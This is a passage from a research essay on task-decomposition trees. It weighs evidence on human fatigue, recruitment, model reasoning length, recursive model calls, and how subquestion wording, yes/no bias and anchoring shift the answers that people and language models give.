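The firmest evidence for fatigue comes from vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for something rare. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount the classic experiment in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a clock hand for two hours to catch an occasional double jump, and their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call decline with time on task one of the most robust findings in cognitive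 psychology, but add that motivation and interest reduce it. The decline also depends on how demanding the task is. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a response to certain items. Over four blocks, their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% when the task was demanding and stayed at about 65% when it was not.

If 99% of child answers are right, a worker at a checking node is watching for something rare, much as in a vigilance task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no loss of detection in this kind of work in the field. It examined 360 specialists who read the breast scans of more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The share of cancers found did not change over 200 cases read without a 20-minute break. The readers did become quicker,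 and they called back fewer women for further tests, down from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case. Since they found as many cancers, most of the difference was false alarms.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the specialists set their own pace and chose their own breaks, while the people watching the clock hand could do neither. The specialists also knew that a mistake could be fatal. They still grew less willing to raise an alarm as they went on, which did no harm where they had been raising too many. In a Norwegian screening programme that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the same drift came with a small fall in cancers found, about 5% over the first 100 cases. A checker in a tree who begins with few false alarms has less to gain from becoming more lenient and may start to let errors through.

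Other evidence on skilled work is mixed, and the effects are mostly small. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees were at least 4% less accurate at reading bone scans after a day of clinical work than before it. In *Take a break*, readers who had no breaks while reading 40 breast scans felt more tired than those who did, but were no less accurate. How tired a worker feels is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

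Claims about "decision fatigue", the idea that making decisions wears out the ability to make good ones, deserve particular suspicion. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including one in which financial analysts' forecasts got less accurate the more of them they issued in a day. However, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that most such studies look for patterns after the fact and have many ways to find one. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested them on Swedish nurses who judge over the telephone how urgently callers need care. If decision fatigue affected these nurses, they should have given their usual verdict more often when tired, or chosen higher urgency ratings to be safe, but the study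 found neither pattern.

Labelling is closer to the work done at a small node, and *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue in labelling after about an hour. A longer project seems at first to show a sharp decline. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of them gave increasingly long runs of the same label.

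But the later batches coincided with deadlines and exams, so the students worked on different days. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Sentiment is hard to judge, so near-perfect agreement raises the possibility that the students were sitting together and talking. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped doing that, and the first batch was not a fair baseline.

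Fatigue seems to be a real problem when people watch for rare errors at a pace they do not control, and when they sit through long sessions they have little reason to care about. Results from school and university tests are consistent with this. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* reports that test-takers guess more and solve items less accurately as the test goes on. By contrast, in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students taking 100-question unit exams did at least as well on the second half as on the first. There is little evidence that fatigue harms people's work when they do varied nodes at their own pace for about an hour and can stop.

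Comparing early nodes with late ones can't isolate the effect of fatigue, because splitting comes first in a tree and combining comes last. If one person works through a tree in an evening, the late errors may only mean that combining is harder. The experimenter can mix nodes from several trees so that each kind of job falls early for some people and late for others, and add questions with known answers at random points. The items given to checkers must include answers known to be wrong, to show whether the checkers are becoming more lenient.

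### Pay, instructions and recruitment

Some of these failures would change with working conditions, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to people in general. Low pay is an obvious possible cause of lazy work, but the evidence is thin. Soylent's tasks paid between four and eight cents, and in Bernstein and colleagues' experience, paying less made the work arrive more slowly but didn't make it worse. This was a passing observation about tasks that all paid very little, so it doesn't show that a decent wage would make no difference.

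Instructions have a clearer effect. Soylent also let users write their own requests, and workers understood the request and made an honest attempt 88% of the time, but only about 71% of the results were flawless. The typical misunderstanding came from requests with two parts. One asked for a picture and for proof that its licence allowed free use, and workers supplied only the picture. Users who put the licence in the title of the request got what they wanted. In the bus tree, the question "What does a kWh cost, and does that include tax?" could fail in the same way. Two nodes, or a reply form with two boxes, would be safer.

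Some errors came from the design rather than from any worker. Soylent gave two phrases from one technical sentence to different people, and each shortened their phrase sensibly. But one cut the main wording and the other cut the words in brackets, so the results did not match, and neither worker could have known. Anyone sorting errors by type needs a separate category for such cases, or they will be misclassified as carelessness.

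Recruitment may matter most of all. Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 workers who checked image descriptions. Some had to get 96% of hidden test questions right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. If people do just enough to get paid, the second group should have slackened. Both groups scored between 93% and 95% on average. When the bar was high and workers could see their score, 200 out of 267 stopped working once they fell below it. A strict standard seems to change who stays more than how hard they try. (The test questions were deliberately easy, which left careful workers little room to improve.)

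The same steadiness means that workers can be selected after only a few trial tasks. On the question-writing task, a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted their final accuracy with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for guessing the overall average for everybody. Five trial nodes of the right kind would therefore give an experimenter a good idea of how well a worker answers, but nobody has shown that five trial splits would identify a good splitter.

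Experimenters partly set the human failure rate by deciding whom to admit and when to send them home, which complicates any claim about how often people fail. A study should report how many people were turned away and how many left, along with their scores if available. Even with better recruitment, reading time would remain a limit. A careful, well-paid programmer still needs several minutes to read ten pages of notes, which leaves little time for anything else in a ten-minute node.

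## How much thinking a model does inside one node

A model can read ten pages of notes within seconds, so the limit on its work is how much it thinks before it answers. Early language models thought very little. Current ones can do more thinking at one node than a person could in 15 minutes, at least when the answer can be checked.

### GPT-3 and nested sums

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 sums with nested brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one version, the model had to answer immediately. In the other, it was given ten worked examples of simplifying a sum one operation at a time, and it wrote out its own steps in the same way before answering.

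Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% at the lowest of three levels of nesting, but only from 2% to 17% at the highest. Across the three levels, the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 59% to 80%. The share of malformed outputs, which had unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps, rose from 4.5% to 26% to 46%. EleutherAI concluded that single steps had become too complex for the model. This is plausible, because each step in a more deeply nested sum requires copying out a longer expression.

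A second test more closely resembled a decomposition tree. It used functions defined in terms of one another. Finding a value of h required two values of g, each of which required two values of f. GPT-3 listed the values it needed, then combined them, working from f back to h. It got 22% right with one layer, 6% with two and 1% with three, which was still better than when it answered immediately.

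That test may be unfair to GPT-3, because the sample prompt that EleutherAI published contains mistakes. The prompt defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), so g(5) needs f(6) and f(2), but the worked example splits it into f(3) and f(7). If the experiment used examples like this one, they taught the model to split problems incorrectly.

### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It can try a method, check the result and switch to another method, all without worked examples.

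The written part of a model's thinking matters a great deal. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models that had to answer without a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at that success rate has doubled about every year since 2019.

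With written reasoning and tools, models get much further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

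*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had roughly even odds of completing a task of that length, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A single model's horizon can now exceed the 25 hours of work that a person gains from 100 quarter-hour helpers in Ought's thought experiment.

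The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is 48 times as long as a quarter-hour node.

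A model with a long horizon can still fail at short nodes. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model will therefore fail at some nodes however often it tries.

People may still think more deeply at nodes that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests of judgement from the November study. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an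 employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up in progress to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to verify. However, much of this work is far bigger than a node, and a person with 15 minutes would probably not design a useful evaluation either.

### How the errors change

A model makes fewer slips in multi-step work when it reasons longer. When LeGris and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of one model, its score on ARC puzzles nearly tripled. At the energy-saving node of the bus tree, a reasoning model can redo the subtraction and multiplication before it replies. Longer reasoning may also affect how readily a model declines a bad question and how confident it sounds.

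Instead of making slips, a model may check the same result repeatedly, which uses extra time and tokens, or answer a larger question than the one it received. Asked what a kWh costs, it might work out a bus's electricity cost per km and return €0.18, and the parent would then multiply by 1.2 a second time. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but a fixed reply format that includes the unit would catch many cases.

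The parent also sees none of the thinking. If the electricity-price worker assumed that the buses charge at night, the parent receives "€0.15" but not the assumption. Some companies show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so experimenters who use their models have no full record either. Ought's scheme was supposed to put all the thinking on record, which a long hidden chain of thought inside a node prevents.

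### When longer reasoning hurts

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to infer rules from examples. In the chess version, a model read 10 to 12 moves and had to say how each piece moves. Some pieces followed ordinary rules, while others followed invented ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the invented rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored under 25%. Non-reasoning models also did better on invented rules in the poker, dice and blackjack versions.

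Jin and colleagues explain this by treating a chain of thought as a series of small subquestions that the model sets itself. In simplified form, the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step k is

$$e_k = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here α (from −1 to 1) is how well aimed the subquestion is, γ (between 0 and 1) is how far its answer shifts the belief, and ε is random error in that answer. If γ = 0.5 and there is no random error, a well-aimed subquestion (α = 1) halves the distance, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (α = −1) increases it by half.

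A fuller version of the theory gives a U-shaped curve, in which error falls up to some number of steps and then rises. If γ is constant, the rise has to come from a separate term for subquestions whose aim varies, because length alone doesn't produce it. Suppose every subquestion is well aimed, the squared error starts at 100 and the random error has a variance of 1. The expected squared error then falls to 25.25 after one step and 6.56 after two, and levels off near 0.33 without ever rising. The theory is therefore mainly a warning about bad splitting, which now happens inside the node, where nobody can inspect it.

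The experiment also has weaknesses. All the reasoning models except o3 were small versions, while the non-reasoning models were large, so size may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. LeGris and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction on ARC puzzles, which also require the solver to infer a rule. Their comparison was cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed. It is worth running both a short and a long reasoning setting on nodes that require inferring a rule.

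### Models that call themselves

A model can also split the work itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a set-up for inputs too long for one model call:

1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It shows the model only the input's length, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input.
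3. The code can call the model again on any part, and can do so in a loop over thousands of parts.
4. Each call returns only its answer, which the code can save as another variable. The model at the top sees a short excerpt of whatever its code prints.
5. The model goes on writing code until it has stored a final answer.

At depth one, the sub-calls are ordinary model calls. At depth two or more, they can have Python sessions and sub-calls of their own, which makes a full decomposition tree.

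The gains are largest when the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test of this kind, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With recursion (and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls), it scored 58 at depth one, 65.5 at depth two and 76 at depth three. But GPT-5 scored 43.9 with a Python session and no sub-calls, so about three quarters of the gain at depth one came from the session. The rest came from sub-calls, because some entries must be read to be classified, and a model without sub-calls had to rely on keywords.

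Depth does not help every model. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The table gives scores on OOLONG, where a model must label nearly every entry in a list and then count or compare the labels.

| Model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 44 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
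| Qwen3-Coder (Zhang and colleagues) | 36 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (Wang) | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 | not run |
| Kimi K2 (Wang) | 86.6 | 60 | 55 | not run |

DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading because the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The jump to 42.1 therefore mostly reflects formatting. Wang also ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, and used shorter texts than the original study. The drop from depth one to depth two amounts to about two questions for DeepSeek and one for Kimi.

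Wang's logs are more informative than the scores. On one question at depth two, DeepSeek labelled every entry, tallied the labels, compared them and kept making new calls to verify answers it already had. The query took 741.5 seconds (over 12 minutes), and the answer was still in the wrong format. On another question, which asked for "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek at depth two didn't read the text and answered from memory with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The question's odd wording may have contributed, since it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", where this test normally has a keyword. Failures also occurred at depth one, where Kimi spent over 20 minutes on a question and returned a line of Python code.

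Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but GPT-5's results don't fit that as a general rule. A better explanation is that depth multiplies whatever faults a model has in running the set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and that its sub-calls repeated the problem one level down.

Even a strong model is still weak at splitting problems. On a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with recursion plus hints on how to split. In mathematics, recursion without hints cut the score from 26% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%. Turkomatic's crowd workers also did much better when somebody corrected their plans.

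### What recursion can do in theory

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) reduce the idea to two operations. A call pauses the current text and opens a new one containing only the subquestion. A return deletes the child's working and adds its answer to the parent's text. They prove that a suitable model with unlimited depth can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps, even if no single text may exceed a length of order S. Ignoring constants, a length of 20 would cover about a million steps. Limiting the depth to one removes this advantage, because a single text that the model keeps summarising can do as much.

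The proof shows what is possible for a model that makes no mistakes, and the depth required can be exponential. The proof also assumes that each node can hold all the text it has to read. Recursion alone doesn't help find one fact in a long document, and Wang's models did worse on that task with recursion than without it.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to hide the rest of the tree. A model trained on the full working of a problem can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in all the training examples. The shortcut does little harm on problems like those in training. On longer ones, the full-view model's accuracy collapsed, while the model that saw only its own subproblem stayed accurate. The result concerns training, so hiding the rest of the tree when prompting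 an existing model may not bring the same benefit.

### When one node can answer the whole question

An experiment on decomposition is hard to interpret if one worker can answer the root question alone. A reasoning model at the root of the bus tree could do all the sums itself in seconds, so a right answer from the tree wouldn't show whether splitting the question works. The combining nodes may even have ignored their children's answers and redone the work, and the records would still look like those of a successful tree.

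Decomposition can also look worse than it is. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone and 60 with recursion. The texts were short enough for the model to handle in one go, so a researcher who tested only this model might wrongly conclude that decomposition does harm.

To test whether splitting a question helps, researchers can run the node worker alone on the root question twice, once with one node's budget and once with the whole tree's budget and tools. If it succeeds with one node's budget, the question is too easy for this worker. If it succeeds only with the whole tree's budget, splitting is one way to organise the work, but one long run does just as well. Splitting has achieved something only if the worker fails both times and the tree succeeds. GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs come close to this last case. The run without sub-calls cost $0.69 per question on average and scored 43.9, while the run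 at depth three cost $0.39 and scored 76.

Some questions are still suitable for testing decomposition even when models have long time horizons. METR leaves out tasks that split trivially into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore still fail at work that is easy in each part but too large to consider all at once, such as comparing every pair of entries in a long list. Such questions test whether a tree can handle a large amount of material, but they are a weaker test of whether it can replace one long line of thought, which was the harder part of Ought's question.

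### Limits by minutes, tokens and visible text

A limit in minutes works for people but is a poor way to limit a model's thinking, because a model's speed depends on the hardware and the provider. On the magic-number task, adding a second level of recursion raised DeepSeek's average time from 89 to 345 seconds, while its token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100. A tight time limit would therefore have cut off the deeper set-up, even though the shallower one used more tokens and would have been cut off by a tight token limit.

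The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes Ought's 15-minute limit, difficulty for the models hardly changed with human time. Splitting a half-hour node into pieces of a few minutes each might therefore make a big difference to people but very little to a model.

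A token limit controls the amount of written thinking, as long as it counts the chain of thought and any sub-calls as well as the reply. It can't eliminate thinking altogether, because GPT-5.5 can often answer three-minute questions with no written reasoning, and those questions are longer than anything in the bus tree. If that length keeps doubling every year, it will pass 15 minutes in a little over two years, and the same token limit will allow more thinking with each new model. Experimenters should also record which answers hit the limit, since a model cut off partway through may return a guess.

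A limit on visible text can be identical for people and models, but it doesn't restrict how long a worker thinks. A worker with only a tariff sheet can't tell whether the town should buy the buses, however long it reasons. The experimenter also has to check what the software adds to the text each worker sees. Yang, Srebro and Li describe one variant in which every child also sees the root question, which would contaminate a decomposition study. Another variant keeps the wording of each subquestion next to its answer in the parent's text, which is harmless and probably useful.

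Limiting how much text a worker sees is a weak restriction when the whole question is short. A hard mathematics problem may fit on one line, and the root worker has to see it, so only a token limit can stop a model from solving it there. For long documents, most of the restriction comes from limiting the visible text.

A fair comparison can give people a limit in minutes and set the model's token limit by trial. One sensible choice is the limit at which the model solves about as many trial nodes as people do in their time. On LeGris and colleagues' puzzles, that limit would fall between the medium and high reasoning settings. Matching accuracy this way makes any difference in the kinds of error easier to see, but the comparison can no longer show which worker is more accurate.

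## How the wording of a subquestion changes the answer

A node worker can't ask the parent what a subquestion means. Wording can change the answer in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. A change of format, such as "(A)" in place of "Case 1", can change the answer even though it shouldn't, because the meaning is the same. An underspecified question has several reasonable readings, and the worker may choose one that the parent did not intend. A question can also contain a number or suggestion that pulls the answer towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

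### Changes of format

Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, and measured how much a model's accuracy changed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this and later work and reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. Another study in the review, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model performed best.

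Some of this sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. They traced much of the variation to rigid answer matching, which can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and to scoring by the probability a model assigns to each permitted answer. In a decomposition tree, a scorer that accepts "1.2 kWh" but not "1.2 kilowatt-hours" would also reject a correct answer because of its wording.

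Small models do seem to be sensitive to wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with seven billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded questions. Newer evidence is more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what to protect first in situations such as rain falling on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these prompts produced no reliable shift in how often the models chose the living subject. However, that rate is an average, and it would also stay the same if rewording flipped many answers, half in each direction.

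Some changes to a question affect models but not people. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 2,578 pairs of original and altered survey questions and collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models. Some changes were typos or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found make no difference to people's answers. All nine models gave significantly different answers for at least some of these changes. Other changes, such as reversing the order of the options or asking whether to "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it, are known to sway people. No model followed the human pattern on all five changes of this kind. The study compared the models with published human trends and did not test the altered questions on people. Its models (Llama 2 and GPT-3.5) are old, so the typo result may not hold for current ones.

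### Leaning towards yes or no

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that this shifts answers by about 10%. A similar tendency could lead a worker to approve wrong answers at a checking node, where the question is often "Is this answer right?"

Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, leaned toward answering yes. She used the model to repeat a study in which 68 French speakers judged whether sentences contained a newly coined word or a new use of an old one. On the 80 sentences that did, the model was right 98.5% of the time and people 91%. On the 40 that did not, the model was right only 77% of the time. The original paper gives no human figure for those 40, so it is unclear whether people lean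 the same way. The model's tendency to say yes may also partly explain why it did better than people on the other 80.

Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the "no" sentences to 99%, while accuracy on the others fell to 94%. The new prompt also contained a worked example of each kind, which may have caused some of the improvement. A checker that made errors at the original rate would accept 23% of wrong answers.

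Models can lean towards "no" as well as "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun tested almost 38,000 question variations and found a bias towards "no" in English. The paper's own results show strong leans in both directions, depending on the model. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave people and models the same questions. In their second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when rephrasing reversed what "no" meant, while the people showed no such tendency.

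A lean towards "no" may be a preference for the word or for its place in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two by asking ten frontier models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, with "yes" listed first in some versions and "no" in others. Write d₁ for the pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and d₂ for the pull when "no" comes first, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

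$$\text{word} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, a large bias towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from a preference for the option listed second. Reasoning reduced the total by about three quarters.

Swapping the words and their order does not reveal every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but when Huang labelled the options A and B, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. The models' biases mattered most on dilemmas where they had no firm view, which suggests that yes-or-no nodes are least reliable when the decision is close.

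Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. For a checking node with a numerical answer, it is simpler to have the checker recalculate the number and let a program compare the two results.

### Taking the question at its word

Suppose the subquestion at the bus tree's consumption node is "How much does an electric bus use per km?" The worker finds a manufacturer's test result and returns 1.2 kWh, which correctly answers one reading of the question. But the parent calculation requires the average for this town, where winter heating raises consumption to 1.8 kWh. At €0.15 per kWh, electricity costs €0.27 per km instead of €0.18. The saving over diesel falls to €0.33 per km, or €1.98 million over 6 million km. That is less than the €2.4 million extra purchase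 cost, so the root answer changes from yes to no. The answer is no whenever consumption exceeds about 1.33 kWh per km.

People make this kind of mistake too. A Turkomatic worker asked for chairs, for example, might list furniture. It is hard to predict whether a person or a model would do better on the bus question, though the 2022 model Wu and colleagues studied needed more spelled out than people did. A driver from a cold town might think of heating at once, and a model might mention it if the reply format left room.

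A worker can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses trees in which a planner splits a question and sends each subquestion to a separate worker. The worker sees only that subquestion, searches a copy of Wikipedia and returns a short report. A third model, which stays the same throughout, writes the final answer from the original question, the subquestions and the reports.

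One question was who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. With a strong planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the subquestions were who his father was and then who the father's mother was, and the tree produced the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie. With a small planner, Qwen3-1.7B, the first subquestion was who his mother was, and the worker's answer, Anne Livingstone, was correct. The next subquestion was who Anne's parents were, so the tree produced the name of his maternal grandmother, Helenor Hay. The worker was the same small model in both runs and made no mistake in either.

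To see how typical this was, Cai and colleagues varied the sizes of the planner and the worker separately on 3,869 questions. The table shows the share of final answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Planner | Worker | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |

The better planner added about 11 points and the better worker about 2.6. Training the small worker on examples of good searches also brought it to 41.8%, level with the large worker. Before training, it almost never searched twice for the same subquestion (11 times in 6,348), while the larger model that supplied the examples did so 40% of the time. Much of the small worker's shortfall probably came from not searching again, which is easier to fix than a bad plan.

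Cai and colleagues conclude that splitting the question is the bottleneck. The results don't include a small planner with a large worker, so they can't rule out that a better worker would partly make up for a bad plan. A better worker could hardly have helped with the Earl's grandmother, because nothing in the subquestion suggested that it was the wrong one to ask. The questions were also easy to answer once they were split well, since each subquestion asked for a fact that the worker could look up. The worker's ability would probably matter more at nodes that require difficult judgement.

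In the study, each tree also did 4.5 to 8.6 points better than the same model working alone. For the smaller models, some of that gain may come from the final answer, which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote for every tree. The fairest comparison is for that model itself, which gained 5.5 points.

Whoever writes the subquestions can prevent many misreadings by stating the conditions. "How many kWh per km does an electric city bus use on average over a year with cold winters, including heating?" leaves much less to guess and still does not reveal that a town is deciding whether to buy. The worker can also state how it interpreted the question when it returns the number. A parent who receives "1.2 kWh, from a test cycle without heating" may notice that the worker answered a different question.

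### Numbers and suggestions in the question

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the wheel numbers, or anchors, gives an anchoring index, here 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

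Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran anchoring questions on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and compared the results with a human anchoring index of about 0.49 from earlier research. The model's median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On invented quantities, which it could not have known, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be sensible, because the anchor was the only information in the question. People are pulled partway toward the anchor even when they know something about the answer. Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge, though many nodes in a real tree are questions of that kind.

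How easily an anchor sways a model may depend on how confident the model is, whether or not it is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models can resist an anchor while confidently wrong, and that unsure models are susceptible even when they are accurate. An experimenter therefore can't treat resistance to an anchor as a sign that the answer is right.

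Longer reasoning may not stop an irrelevant number in a question from shifting a model's answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models business scenarios with and without such a number. It pulled every model's answers towards it, by 16% of the answer scale on average, and longer reasoning did not reduce the pull. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced it on all five anchoring scenarios, but by less than a tenth. Five scenarios is a small sample, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens of reasoning on a scenario. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), by contrast, found that reasoning gave some protection.

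The largest effects come from a task that closely resembles checking. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in 123 short passages and told them how many to expect. The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high number than when given the low one, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but these models reported too few errors whatever number they were given.

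One passage had four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it reported the same one and five false ones, including four spaces that were not in the text. Yang notes that the models may have been following instructions, since the prompt presented the number as a fact. The cause hardly matters in a decomposition tree, because a parent who writes "find the two mistakes in this calculation" is likely to get two mistakes back either way.

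In the bus tree, a parent might ask, "Electricity costs about €0.20 per kWh, doesn't it?" Suppose the worker would otherwise have said €0.15, and the suggestion closes 49% of the gap, in line with Bose's human figure. The answer becomes €0.1745, or €0.17 to the nearest cent, which is enough to turn the root answer to no. A worker with the tariff sheet has little reason to move. It is safest to leave the parent's own guess out of the subquestion, whoever the worker is. (If the guess is false and the question takes it for granted, the worker has the further problem of a false premise.)

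### A paraphrase test

An experimenter can measure sensitivity to wording by asking each node's question in several paraphrases, several times each, and comparing the answers in pairs. A model may give different answers to identical questions, so the wording effect is the share of pairs that differ across wordings minus the share that differ within the same wording. Huang made a similar correction, subtracting the variation between repeated answers from the spread across wordings.

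If five wordings of the consumption question get four answers each, the 20 answers form 190 pairs, of which 30 come from the same wording and 160 from different wordings. If the answers differ in 56 of the 160 pairs (35%) and 3 of the 30 (10%), the wording effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. Answers count as different only if the parent would treat them differently, so "1.2 kWh" and "1.20 kilowatt-hours" are the same.

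The subtraction has a useful property. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a under one wording and qₐ its probability under another. If the answers are independent, then on average

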